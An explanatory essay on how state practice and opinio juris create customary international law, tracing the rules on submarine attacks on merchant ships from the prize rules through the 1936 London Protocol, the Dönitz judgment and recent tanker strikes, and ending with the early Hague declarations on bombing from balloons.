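# How state practice with new weapons and cyber tools became customary international law, and what it suggests for AI agents

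## How the conduct of states becomes law

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that arises from what states do and what they accept as law. It binds even states that never signed anything, whereas a treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. The difference matters for new weapons because states have often used a weapon before agreeing on written rules for it. Submarines, bombers, armed drones and cyber operations all raised the question of how the first users' conduct, and others' reactions to it, affected the law. The same question now arises for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

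Discussions of customary international law usually start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court for disputes between states. The article directs the Court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, with judicial decisions and scholars' writings as aids. Paragraph 1(b) describes custom as "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". A committee of jurists proposed the phrase in 1920 for the ICJ's predecessor, and the drafters of 1945 kept it unchanged. Read literally, the phrase is backwards, because practice is the evidence of custom. Haggenmacher (2021), in *An archaeological look at 'international custom as evidence of a general practice'*, remarks that lawyers universally treat the formula as the authentic definition of custom, yet have never stopped complaining about its wording.

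The fullest guide to applying it is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission is a UN body whose job is to codify and develop international law. The sixteen conclusions do not themselves bind states, but they carry weight, mainly because of how states receive the Commission's work, and also because the Commission surveys state conduct thoroughly and works closely with governments.

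### Practice and opinio juris

A rule of customary international law exists when there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. Lawyers call the second element *opinio juris*, the conviction that a practice is legally required or permitted rather than merely useful or polite. Neither element is enough alone. Governments almost always roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it, so the International Law Commission uses it as an example of mere habit. The Commission calls a conviction with no practice behind it "mere aspiration".

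Anyone who asserts a rule has to prove each element separately. One document may be evidence of both, since a national court's judgment is an act of the state and may also set out the state's view of the law. But conduct alone does not prove legal conviction, which matters constantly with weapons. A government may fire a missile because missiles are effective or because voters expect it to, so the launch alone is not evidence of the government's legal position.

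State practice means what states do, what they say officially and what they deliberately refrain from doing. It can come from any branch of the state, and includes troop movements, weapons deployments, laws, court decisions, diplomatic notes and votes on resolutions. The International Law Commission sets no fixed ranking among these, so a diplomatic protest may weigh as much as a naval patrol. Conduct that other states do not know about cannot contribute to custom, which is a serious difficulty for secret cyber operations. Companies, armed groups and private persons do not make custom, but a state may do so by endorsing or reacting to their acts.

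A state's practice is assessed as a whole, and it may carry less weight if it is contradictory. The Commission gives Greece as an example. The Greek supreme court held that a foreign state had no immunity for its armed forces' wartime acts. A special supreme court then took the opposite view, the government refused to enforce the first ruling, and the supreme court later changed its position. The ICJ concluded that Greek practice, taken together, contradicted the exception to immunity that the first ruling had supported. A state's defence and foreign ministries can likewise contradict each other over a weapon.

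The clearest evidence of opinio juris is a public statement that custom permits, forbids or requires the conduct. Military manuals, published legal advice, diplomatic correspondence and explanations of votes can also be evidence. A considered statement by a minister usually outweighs a casual remark or the view of a junior official. Conduct that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests is better evidence of a legal conviction than conduct that suits it. The responses of states that are affected by the conduct, or otherwise in a position to react, also matter. Their silence can amount to acceptance, which lawyers call acquiescence, but only if they knew of the claim and had reason to object.

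The practice must also be general, which the International Law Commission defines as "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". No fixed number of states is required. Nearly every state exchanges diplomats, so a rule about diplomats needs broad support in practice, while a rule about something that rarely happens can rest on fewer instances. The participating states should include those that had a chance to apply the supposed rule, and they should reflect the different interests and regions involved. Consistency means near uniformity, so a few departures do not prevent a rule from forming, but a real split does. In the 1951 *Fisheries* case, the ICJ found that a ten-mile limit had not become a general rule because some states used it and others used different limits.

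State practice can become customary law without lasting for any minimum period. A long history helps mainly because it tends to include more practice from more states, but a short one can meet the standard if the practice is already general. Some time must still pass, because a practice has to emerge before states can accept it as law, and the International Law Commission therefore rejects the idea of "instant custom".

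### The test in the North Sea judgment

The leading judgment on how state conduct becomes law arose from a dispute between West Germany and its neighbours, Denmark and the Netherlands, over how to divide the continental shelf under the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the nearest coasts of the two neighbours. Germany's coast bends inward, so lines drawn from either side would converge in front of it and leave it a small share. A 1958 convention provided for equidistance where the neighbours had no agreement and no special circumstances justified another line, but it did not bind Germany. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore had to show that equidistance had become customary law.

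In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice (1969) found that states' use of the equidistance method to draw continental shelf boundaries had not made the method customary law. The parties to the case had cited some fifteen boundaries that followed it. Over half of the states involved had joined the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf or soon would, so they were presumably just applying the convention. The Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the other states thought custom obliged them to use the method, and they had other reasons to use it, such as convenience. Even many more boundaries like these would not have changed the Court's conclusion.

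The Court required practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", included the states whose interests the rule specially affected, and showed a general recognition of a legal rule or obligation. The convention had been in force for less than five years, but the Court said that so short a period did not in itself prevent a customary rule from forming, provided that the practice within it met this standard.

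In its judgment, the Court spoke of a belief that the practice is obligatory. That wording suits a claimed duty, such as drawing a boundary in a particular way, but a government that uses a new weapon usually claims a right to use it. The International Law Commission covers both situations by asking whether states acted with a sense of "legal right or obligation".

### Permission, prohibition and the absence of a specific rule

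An inquiry into custom on a new weapon may find a permissive rule, which allows states to use the weapon in a certain way, a prohibitive rule, which forbids that use, or no specific rule. It may find no specific rule because there is too little practice, because practice is too divided, or because nobody can show that states acted from legal conviction.

The absence of a ban does not amount to a permission, as the *Right of Passage* case of 1960, which the International Law Commission cites, illustrates. Portugal had repeatedly moved troops and armed police across Indian territory to reach its enclaves, and argued that the authorities had always let them through. The ICJ found that years of toleration had given Portugal no right of passage for these forces, because Portugal had needed authorisation each time and nothing in the record showed that Britain or, later, India had been obliged to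 give it.

A state that relies only on the lack of a ban is in a weaker position than one that relies on a rule permitting its conduct. It cannot answer a protest by invoking a right, and its critics can work towards a ban without first overturning an accepted right.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the third outcome. In its advisory opinion on their legality, the International Court of Justice (1996) found unanimously that neither custom nor treaty specifically authorised their threat or use, and by eleven votes to three that neither comprehensively and universally prohibited it. The court explained that the lack of authorisation did not in itself make their use illegal, because states have made particular weapons illegal by prohibiting them and do not need specific authorisation under international law to use a weapon.

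### What applies when there is no specific rule

Lawyers fall back on two starting points in such a case. One favours the freedom of the state and comes from *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, decided in 1927. A French ship, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas. Turkey convicted a French officer, and France argued that only French courts could try him. Restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed", the judges said, so they looked for a rule that forbade the Turkish prosecution. They found none and held that Turkey had acted lawfully.

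The *Lotus* judgment contains a large exception to its own presumption, which people who cite the presumption sometimes forget. A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. For an operation on foreign soil, the acting state therefore has to find such a rule and cannot presume that it is free to act.

In the nuclear case, some states relied on the presumption to argue that they were free to use nuclear weapons unless someone could prove a prohibition. Others answered that remarks in a case about a collision had no bearing on nuclear war, and disputed whether those remarks still held in modern law. The International Court of Justice did not have to choose, because the nuclear powers that appeared before it either accepted or did not dispute that the law of armed conflict limited their freedom. It therefore mattered little who had the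 burden of proof.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how war is fought. Since 1899 it has included the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at that year's Hague peace conference. When no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology.

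In the same opinion, the Court names two cardinal principles. Under the principle of distinction, states must never target civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The second principle forbids causing combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning harm beyond what is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military objective. The Court also refers to proportionality, though not as a cardinal principle, and the term has two meanings. In the law of armed conflict, it rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In self-defence, it requires the whole response to be proportional to the armed attack that provoked it.

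In paragraph 86 of the opinion, the Court concluded that these principles apply to nuclear weapons, even though most of them were established before such weapons existed. Nuclear weapons differ from conventional arms in both kind and scale, but the principles cover every kind of weapon, including those not yet invented. No state had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were new, and Russia, Britain and the United States had each told the judges that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons.

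The two starting points conflict less than they seem to. Under *Lotus*, a state does not need permission before it fields a new weapon, but the Martens clause and the general principles still limit how the state may use that weapon, even when no specific rule bans it.

General principles, though, may not settle whether a weapon is lawful as such. The Court thought nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering, but could not conclude with certainty that every use would break them. The principles also apply only in armed conflict. The law on the use of force, chiefly the UN Charter's prohibition of force and its exception for self-defence, governs whether a state may resort to force in the first place. Those provisions mention no particular weapon and apply to all of them. A strike has to satisfy both bodies of law, so using an illegal weapon is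 unlawful even in self-defence.

### How treaties and custom feed each other

A treaty may write down a custom that already exists. It may also settle one that was still emerging, which lawyers call crystallisation. Or it may introduce a new rule that states outside the treaty later begin to follow because they regard it as general law. The International Law Commission accepts all three routes but warns against assuming the third lightly, and it always requires practice and opinio juris beyond the treaty's text.

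Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become custom through crystallisation or through later acceptance, but the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. The drafting history counted against them because the experts had proposed equidistance hesitantly and partly as an experiment. The convention also allowed states to make reservations, which are declarations opting out of part of a treaty, to the equidistance article but not to the articles on the basic right to the shelf. Since no state can opt out of general custom at will, the Court inferred that the negotiators had not regarded equidistance as existing or emerging custom.

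The Hague Regulations of 1907, by contrast, began as an annex to a treaty and became customary law. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that all civilised nations recognised the regulations' humanitarian rules and treated them as a statement of the laws and customs of war. The International Court of Justice relied on that finding in 1996. It added that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law bind every state, whether or not it has ratified the conventions that contain them.

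Evidence for this kind of growth is hard to collect. When two parties to a treaty follow it in dealing with each other, they may be doing so only because the treaty binds them, so their conduct is weak evidence of custom. The conduct of states outside the treaty, and of parties towards those states, is better evidence, but as more states join, fewer outsiders remain to observe.

Bans on particular weapons have mostly begun as treaties. The Court observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, such as the conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. UN General Assembly resolutions have less legal force than treaties. They can show what states believe the law to be and encourage a practice to grow, but they cannot create custom by themselves.

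### States that count for more, and states that opt out

A state is specially affected when a rule particularly concerns its interests or activities, so its practice matters more in identifying the rule. The International Law Commission gives the example of navigation at sea, where nobody could sensibly identify a custom without looking at the practice of coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. The Commission says the term does not refer to power, but the distinction is hard to maintain for weapons because the states that own an advanced weapon are often also the powerful ones. Under the Commission's wording, a state likely to be targeted with the weapon could also claim to be specially affected.

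A persistent objector is a state that is exempt from a customary rule because it objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming. It must make its objection known to other states and maintain it after the rule has formed, at least whenever silence could suggest that it has dropped the objection. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound. The Commission's example is the territorial sea, the belt of water under a coastal state's sovereignty. As a rule allowing a width of up to twelve miles took shape, some states that favoured narrower limits refused to have wider ones enforced against them. An objector exempts only itself, but if a significant number of states object, there is no general practice accepted as law, and so no rule for any state. The Commission leaves open how the doctrine relates to peremptory norms, the small group of rules from which states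 may not depart even by agreement.

### Ten uses of one device

Suppose a state called Norland invents a device that stalls every engine within a kilometre and uses it ten times in wars with its neighbours. Everyone knows about all ten uses.

In one version of events, Norland declares after each use that the law of armed conflict entitles it to stop enemy vehicles this way. Its neighbours have lost whole convoys to the device and have strong reason to object, but for years they say nothing. A dozen armies on several continents buy the device, use it in the same way and write the same entitlement into their manuals. A permissive rule has probably formed, because other armies copied Norland's ten uses and the neighbours did not object.

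In a different scenario, Norland uses the device the same ten times, but the reactions change. Its neighbours protest each time that the device is illegal. Other states that could easily build it announce that custom forbids it, and keep it out of their arsenals for that reason. Norland doesn't claim a right to use it, and pleads exceptional circumstances. If that pattern is widespread and consistent enough, a ban emerges and any further use breaches it. Norland might have escaped the ban as a persistent objector if it had openly rejected it from the first protest onward. Its lawyers could also have argued, more boldly, that there was no ban at all, because Norland was specially affected as the only state ever to use the device, and the practice was not general enough without its participation.

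In the last version, two neighbours protest, a third copies the device without giving any legal reason, and most governments, which were unaffected, ignore the matter. Norland says only that the device works. No specific rule emerges from this, however often Norland uses the device. Norland needed no permission to field it, but the general principles govern each use. Stalling an armoured column in open country would raise little difficulty. If the same kilometre contained a hospital's ambulances and the generators that power its wards, the commander would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and call off the attack if that harm was excessive.

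## Submarines: does breaking a rule change it?

Customary law can change through practice only if some states begin to do what the existing rule forbids. The start of a new rule looks like a violation of the old one, so lawyers need a way to tell the two apart. Submarine warfare is a hard test of any such method. The rules on how warships must treat merchant ships were older than the submarine. The major naval powers broke these rules on a huge scale in both world wars, but agreed to them again in writing between the wars.

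### When a breach confirms the rule

The International Court of Justice's test comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. A US reservation prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they had to decide whether custom also prohibited the use of force, even though states often use it. In paragraph 186 of its 1986 judgment, the court said that state practice need not conform perfectly to a rule for the rule to be custom. It is enough that states generally follow the rule and that inconsistent conduct has generally been treated as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule.

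If a state appears to break a rule but excuses its conduct by appealing to exceptions or justifications within that rule, it confirms the rule, whether or not the excuse is valid.

A rule can still lapse under this test. Custom requires practice as well as opinio juris, so a rule that hardly any state follows is at risk however often governments endorse it. A rule is also at risk once violators claim a right to do what it forbids, instead of making excuses, and other states stop objecting.

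### Stop, search and rescue

Under the traditional law, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning but had to treat a merchant ship, even an enemy one, as civilian. Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* describes the procedure, called the prize rules or cruiser rules. The warship stopped the merchant ship, searched it, and took it as a prize into port, where a court of the captor's country ruled on the seizure. The captor could sink the prize only in special circumstances, usually because it could not bring the ship in, and only after moving the passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety. A merchant ship that refused to stop or fought back lost this protection.

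The prize rules suited large surface ships, but a submarine had to surface to stop and search a ship, which meant giving up its main advantage. The merchant ship could then ram it, fire on it or radio for help. Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare* reports that the ocean-going German boats of the First World War could stay under water for 24 to 32 hours at about five knots. They made ten to fourteen knots on the surface, while destroyers made up to thirty. A submarine also had little room for a captured crew and few sailors to spare for taking a prize into port.

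Britain made surfacing even more dangerous by sending out Q-ships, which looked like harmless freighters but carried naval crews and hidden guns. It had 77 of these decoys in November 1917. A U-boat captain who followed the prize rules could not know whether the next freighter was a Q-ship.

### The first campaign and the neutral reaction

Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area on 2 November 1914, and Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone on 4 February 1915. Each government called its measure a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to an enemy's earlier violation. Germany warned that it would destroy enemy merchant ships in the zone and might not be able to spare neutral ones. The United States, then neutral, replied within a week that it would hold Germany to "strict accountability" for the loss of American ships and lives.

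On 7 May 1915 a U-boat sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, more than a hundred of them American. The United States protested in a series of notes. Germany restricted its campaign, but in March 1916 another U-boat torpedoed the *Sussex*, a French passenger ferry, in the English Channel, and President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off relations. In the Sussex pledge of 4 May 1916, Germany promised not to sink merchant ships without warning and without saving lives, unless they tried to escape or resisted. The pledge largely restated the prize rules. Germany reserved its freedom to reconsider if the United States did not get Britain to respect the law of the sea, but Wilson refused to accept this condition.

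Germany abandoned the pledge on 1 February 1917 and began sinking ships in the zone without warning, including neutral ones. The United States broke off relations two days later and declared war in April. Over the whole war, U-boats sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships, totalling over twelve million tons, according to Christopher Hart and David Wallace's *The Silent Service* (Lieber Institute, 2025).

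Under the later Nicaragua test, these sinkings did little to weaken the rule. The strongest neutral state treated them as breaches and eventually went to war partly over them. A state that pleads reprisal also concedes, as Robertson points out, that its conduct would be illegal if the enemy had not broken the law first. Another German argument, which lasted longer, was that merchant ships that sailed in naval convoys or had orders to attack submarines were doing the work of warships and could be treated as such. Britain and the United States rejected this.

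### Writing the rule down again

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed to abolish the submarine. The other powers condemned the German campaign but wanted to keep their boats. They agreed on a draft treaty that applied the prize rules to submarines and provided for trying offenders "as if for an act of piracy". It also banned any use of submarines as commerce destroyers. France did not ratify it, and it never entered into force.

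The Washington delegates also left "merchant craft" undefined, which mattered later. According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, the head of the Italian delegation asked for a definition, and Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, answered that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only confuse it.

In 1930 the same five powers (Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan) signed a naval treaty in London. They dropped the idea of banning submarine attacks on commerce, and Article 22 instead required submarines to follow the rules for surface ships. No warship could sink a merchant vessel without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, except after "persistent refusal to stop" or "active resistance to visit or search". Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only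 if land or another ship was near enough, given the sea and weather, to make the people in them safe.

The lawyers who drafted Article 22 recorded one qualification in a report of 3 April 1930. They wrote that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship that was "at the moment participating in hostilities" in a way that made it lose its immunity, but they did not list which activities would do so.

Most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. On 6 November 1936 its supporters copied it into a separate document, the London Protocol, so that other states could join. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* records eleven signatories, counting India and the Irish Free State, and 37 further parties by January 1939. Germany joined on 23 November 1936. It had already accepted the rules in 1935, and the First Lord of the Admiralty assured the House of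 Commons that Germany would "never again" resort to unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935).

States soon acted to enforce the Protocol. During the Spanish Civil War, submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning, and in 1937 a group of European powers agreed at Nyon, in Switzerland, that their navies would counter-attack such submarines and destroy them if possible. The Council of the League of Nations condemned the attacks as contrary to established international law. Just before the Second World War, the rule had a widely accepted text, and states had recently treated departures from it as breaches.

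### Two unrestricted campaigns

Germany began the war with a prize ordinance that copied its wording almost exactly from the Protocol, then departed from it in a series of orders. On 21 September 1939 the navy told U-boats to attack any ship, neutral or not, that sailed without lights at night in the English Channel. On 17 October it extended attacks without warning to all enemy merchant ships, arguing that they could be expected to resist. In January 1940 it authorised U-boats to sink nearly all ships without warning in parts of the North Sea and other waters near enemy coasts, with exceptions for American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships.

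Britain had meanwhile drawn its merchant fleet into the fighting. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, put many of them in escorted convoys and ordered them to radio the position of any submarine they saw. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had told merchant ships to ram U-boats if possible.

The United States, which had led the neutral protests of 1915, abandoned the prize rules on its first day in the war. At the Washington conference in 1922, its delegation had stated that Americans' sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order was secret, so it gave neutral ships no warning. However, few neutral ships were in the Pacific apart from Soviet ones, which American submarines generally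 left alone. American submarines sank about sixty per cent of the nine million tons of merchant shipping that Japan lost in the war.

Historians disagree about how far the order was a reaction to Japan's conduct. Theodore Roscoe described it as more a "military imperative" than a reprisal. J. E. Talbott argues that the navy had decided on unrestricted warfare some time before Pearl Harbor, once it had a long-range submarine that could wage it. Fenrick reports both views in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*. Both make reprisal a less convincing explanation of American motives. But the Nicaragua test depends on the justification a state offers and how other states respond, and no government announced that the Protocol no longer bound it.

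### What the Nuremberg judges decided

After the war, the Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats and, from January 1943, the whole German navy. The charges included waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 Protocol. The prosecution told the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg that U-boats had attacked all merchant ships, enemy and neutral, since 3 September 1939. Dönitz replied that the navy had always complied with the Protocol, so his defence did not depend on showing that the rule no longer applied.

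The Nuremberg judges declined to convict Dönitz for submarine attacks on British armed merchant ships. They noted that the ships carried guns, sailed in escorted convoys, had orders to ram submarines, and sent position reports that made them part of the navy's intelligence network. The judges confined the finding to "the actual circumstances of this case" and did not say whether the Protocol failed to protect the ships because they were no longer merchant vessels or because they were offering active resistance.

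His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had argued for both. He asked the judges to imagine a fast, unarmed 20,000-ton ship escorted by a slow trawler with two guns. A submarine could sink the ship without warning, because sailing in convoy counted as resistance. It would be absurd, he said, if moving the same guns onto the ship's deck made it immune.

The judges found, however, that Dönitz had violated the Protocol by ordering U-boats to sink neutral ships without warning inside declared zones. They reasoned that both sides had used such zones in the First World War and the negotiators of 1922, 1930 and 1936 knew this, yet the Protocol made no exception for the zones.

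Kranzbühler had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same silence. He argued that the negotiators would have discussed a familiar practice if they had wanted to abolish it. He also argued that the law of the sea changes when new techniques force navies to adopt methods that they first excuse as reprisals, then use without any excuse, and finally come to regard as lawful. This is a fair account of how a violation could become a new rule, but the judges did not accept that this had happened with zones. Mallison and Mallison criticise the judges for overlooking how many neutral ships sailed in Allied convoys or under British control, where their conduct was indistinguishable from that of enemy ships.

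The judges then turned to two orders Dönitz had issued about survivors, War Order 154 in 1939 and the Laconia order in September 1942. The second came after a U-boat sank the British troopship *Laconia*, which was carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners of war. The U-boat's captain began a rescue and promised over the radio not to attack ships that came to help, but an American aircraft bombed the U-boat while it was towing lifeboats. Dönitz then forbade all attempts at rescue.

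The prosecution said these orders amounted to instructions to kill survivors. The International Military Tribunal found this unproven, although it thought the orders were ambiguous and deserved the "strongest censure". It did find that Dönitz had ordered his crews not to carry out the Protocol's rescue provisions. He argued that rescue endangered the submarine and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a commander who cannot rescue the people on board a merchant ship must let it pass rather than sink it.

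The judges thus found Dönitz guilty of breaching the Protocol, both by the attacks on neutral ships and by the orders against rescue. But they said they did not base his sentence on these breaches, in view of all the facts proved and in particular a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway. They also cited written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. They sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison on other grounds.

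Fenrick calls this the only known time that a *tu quoque* plea, the argument that the accuser did the same, succeeded in a war crimes trial. But the plea affected only the punishment. If the judges had thought that Allied conduct had abolished the rule, they would have had no reason to find Dönitz guilty of breaking it.

### Did the rule survive, shrink or lapse?

There have been three readings of the wartime record since 1945. One is that the Protocol remained fully in force and the belligerents violated it. Robertson defended this reading in a 1956 lecture, arguing that the Nuremberg judges had only been lenient about the sentence. No party has renounced the Protocol, and Tonga and Fiji confirmed in the 1970s that they were still bound by it.

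Another reading is that the Protocol lapsed between belligerents. The American naval lawyer Alex Kerr wrote in 1955 that it was "defunct". The legal scholar D. P. O'Connell concluded from the Dönitz trial that "no legal text" now governed submarine operations in wartime, because a submarine could hardly ever act on the surface at minimal risk. Fenrick does not go so far, but adds that the Protocol was fragile because it favoured states with strong surface fleets, Britain above all, and in a general war an opponent that relied on submarines would gain little from obeying it.

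Mallison and Mallison defend a position between these two, that the Protocol protects only merchant ships that take no part in the war effort. They rely on the drafters' report of 1930 and on the conduct of Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, which all treated merchant ships integrated into the war effort as targets. They present this as the correct interpretation of the original text, but it could also be seen as practice narrowing the rule, since the drafters spoke of ships participating "at the moment" and the wartime navies applied the idea to whole fleets.

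The post-war American manuals fit the narrowed reading best. A note in the 1955 manual treated the Protocol's rules as declaratory of custom. The manual also allowed attacks without warning on enemy merchant ships that sailed in convoy, assisted enemy intelligence or acted as naval auxiliaries, and on armed ships if there was reason to believe the weapons were for offensive use. The navy would not have needed to list these exceptions if it had considered the Protocol dead, and it would have had trouble justifying all of them if it had thought the war left the rules unchanged.

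The 1987 manual went further, allowing attacks without warning on merchant ships with any armament. It also allowed them on ships that the enemy had integrated into its "war-fighting/war-sustaining effort", if obeying the Protocol would put the attacker in imminent danger or prevent it from accomplishing its mission. Robertson observes that, for surface warships, the Protocol's limits then applied only when the merchant ship was defenceless and sinking it without warning offered no clear military advantage. He regards the manual as an American claim that other states could accept or reject.

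The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, which an international group of lawyers and naval officers wrote in a personal capacity, also supports a narrowed rule, but with tighter limits. It holds submarines to the same rules as surface ships and keeps the duty to move the people aboard a captured merchant ship to safety before destroying it. It accepts attacks on enemy merchant ships that sail in convoy, gather intelligence, resist, or carry weapons able to damage a warship. For other ships, the test is whether they make "an effective contribution to military action", a stricter standard than helping to sustain the enemy's war economy.

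Experts still disagree about how far that manual describes existing law. Mantı (2025), in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, says the newer Newport Manual was written partly because of these doubts. The US Naval War College published *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition* in 2025, and its editors present it as a restatement of existing law only. Like the earlier manual, it applies the same rules to submarines and surface warships.

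There is little recent submarine practice to compare with the manuals. When an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate *IRIS Dena* off Sri Lanka on 4 March 2026, it was only the fourth time since 1945 that a submarine had sunk a warship. The Protocol did not cover the attack, because the target was a warship. In *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, Kraska (2026) contrasted this with attacks on merchant ships, writing in the present tense that the Protocol requires submarines to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in safety before sinking it, subject to the two exceptions in its text. Kraska leads work on the Newport Manual but was writing for himself, so his article is evidence of expert opinion and not of the US government's position.

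The law on rescue after a battle has moved some way towards Dönitz's argument. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for the shipwrecked. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* explains that a submarine may instead pass on the survivors' location if surfacing would expose it to undue danger. This does not overturn what the Nuremberg judges said about the Protocol, because the Convention deals only with survivors after an attack, whether or not the attack was lawful. The Protocol forbids the attack itself if the ship is still protected and its crew cannot be made safe.

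The claim that the Protocol has lapsed is therefore the weakest of the three. Later manuals and experts still rely on its rules, and the wartime governments mostly excused their conduct rather than denying the rule. The text and the convictions support the claim that the Protocol survived intact, but that claim does not easily explain the acquittal over armed British ships. The narrowed reading explains both the convictions and the acquittal. Its drawback is that a rule can pass the Nicaragua test, which shows only whether the rule still exists, while protecting few sailors. If a state can bring nearly every enemy cargo ship under an exception, it still confirms the rule each time it appeals to the exception.

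### The dispute over tankers

The open question now is which merchant ships count as part of the war effort, and it has come up more often in attacks by aircraft and drones than in attacks by submarines. In the 1980s Iraq attacked tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran attacked neutral ships to put pressure on the Gulf states that supported Iraq. Robertson took this as a sign that states would largely ignore the Protocol whenever they were able to attack an enemy's trade. Neutral governments, including the United States, responded with diplomacy and naval escorts.

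The issue returned when Ukraine struck two Gambian-flagged tankers that served Russia's oil trade in the Black Sea. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* raises the possibility that the lack of protest was a tacit endorsement, which could widen the legal definition of a military objective. In 2026 the United States struck three tankers carrying Iranian oil. ThePrint reports that Washington argued the oil would help support Iran's military activities, and that the opposing view is that carrying commercial oil is not taking part in a war.

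*Naval warfare* (September 2026), a joint document from the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, takes a more protective position. Egypt, Indonesia and the International Committee of the Red Cross co-chaired the consultations behind it. Its guidance prohibits attacks on merchant ships, including tankers, "unless and for such time as" they qualify as military objectives. The document creates no new obligations, and it leaves room for argument about when oil exports make a tanker a military objective.

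It is too early to treat the muted reaction to the tanker strikes as acquiescence, because many governments had political reasons to keep quiet about attacks on Russian or Iranian oil. The protests are also hard to use as legal evidence. The Maritime Executive's *Turkish Owner and Crew File War Crimes Complaint Over Ukrainian Ship Attack* reports that a Turkish shipowner and the surviving crew of a cargo ship filed a complaint, but private parties do not make custom. An objection from Germany would count, and Germany reportedly warned Ukraine in November 2026 against attacking Russian shipping in the Baltic. But according to The Maritime Executive's *Germany Warns Ukraine Not to Attack Russian Shipping in the Baltic*, its concern was that the war might spread to new regions, which is a political objection rather than a legal one.

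## Aerial bombing: heavy use under unsettled rules

The naval powers had at least agreed on a text about submarines, so lawyers could argue over who had broken it. States accepted a temporary ban on aerial bombing before aircraft could do much harm, failed to agree on detailed rules once aircraft could, and then burned down dozens of cities. This raises the question of whether widespread use can make a practice lawful when no clear rule forbade it.

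### The balloon declarations

Russia called the Hague peace conference of 1899 partly because it did not want to pay for a field gun to match Austria's new one. Its programme included a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990) describes how smaller states welcomed the idea as a way to hold back richer ones, while France, Germany, Britain and the United States had told their delegates to oppose it. Parks, a US Army lawyer, sharply criticised most attempts to regulate bombing. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and U.S. Views on Targeting Law* (2021) calls his article a key resource for lawyers who advise on air strikes today.

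An American artillery officer, Captain William Crozier, saved the proposed ban by making it temporary. He argued that a ban was right for the time being because the balloons of 1899 could not be steered, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a steerable craft might decide a battle at a critical point and so shorten a war. He proposed a five-year ban, and the conference agreed.

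The declaration was weak in other ways too. Its text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped binding them once a non-party joined either side. Britain never ratified it. Russia and Japan did, so it covered their war of 1904–05, but neither had a practical way to bomb from the air. It expired on 4 September 1905, the day before they made peace.

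The second Hague conference renewed the ban in 1907, to last until the end of a third conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. But by 1907 airships could be steered, and the states that might use them had lost interest in a ban. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia neither signed nor ratified it, and Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to join. Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy invaded it, according to the Dutch government's list of parties, Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. The declaration did not restrict Italy's bombers because Italy had never joined.

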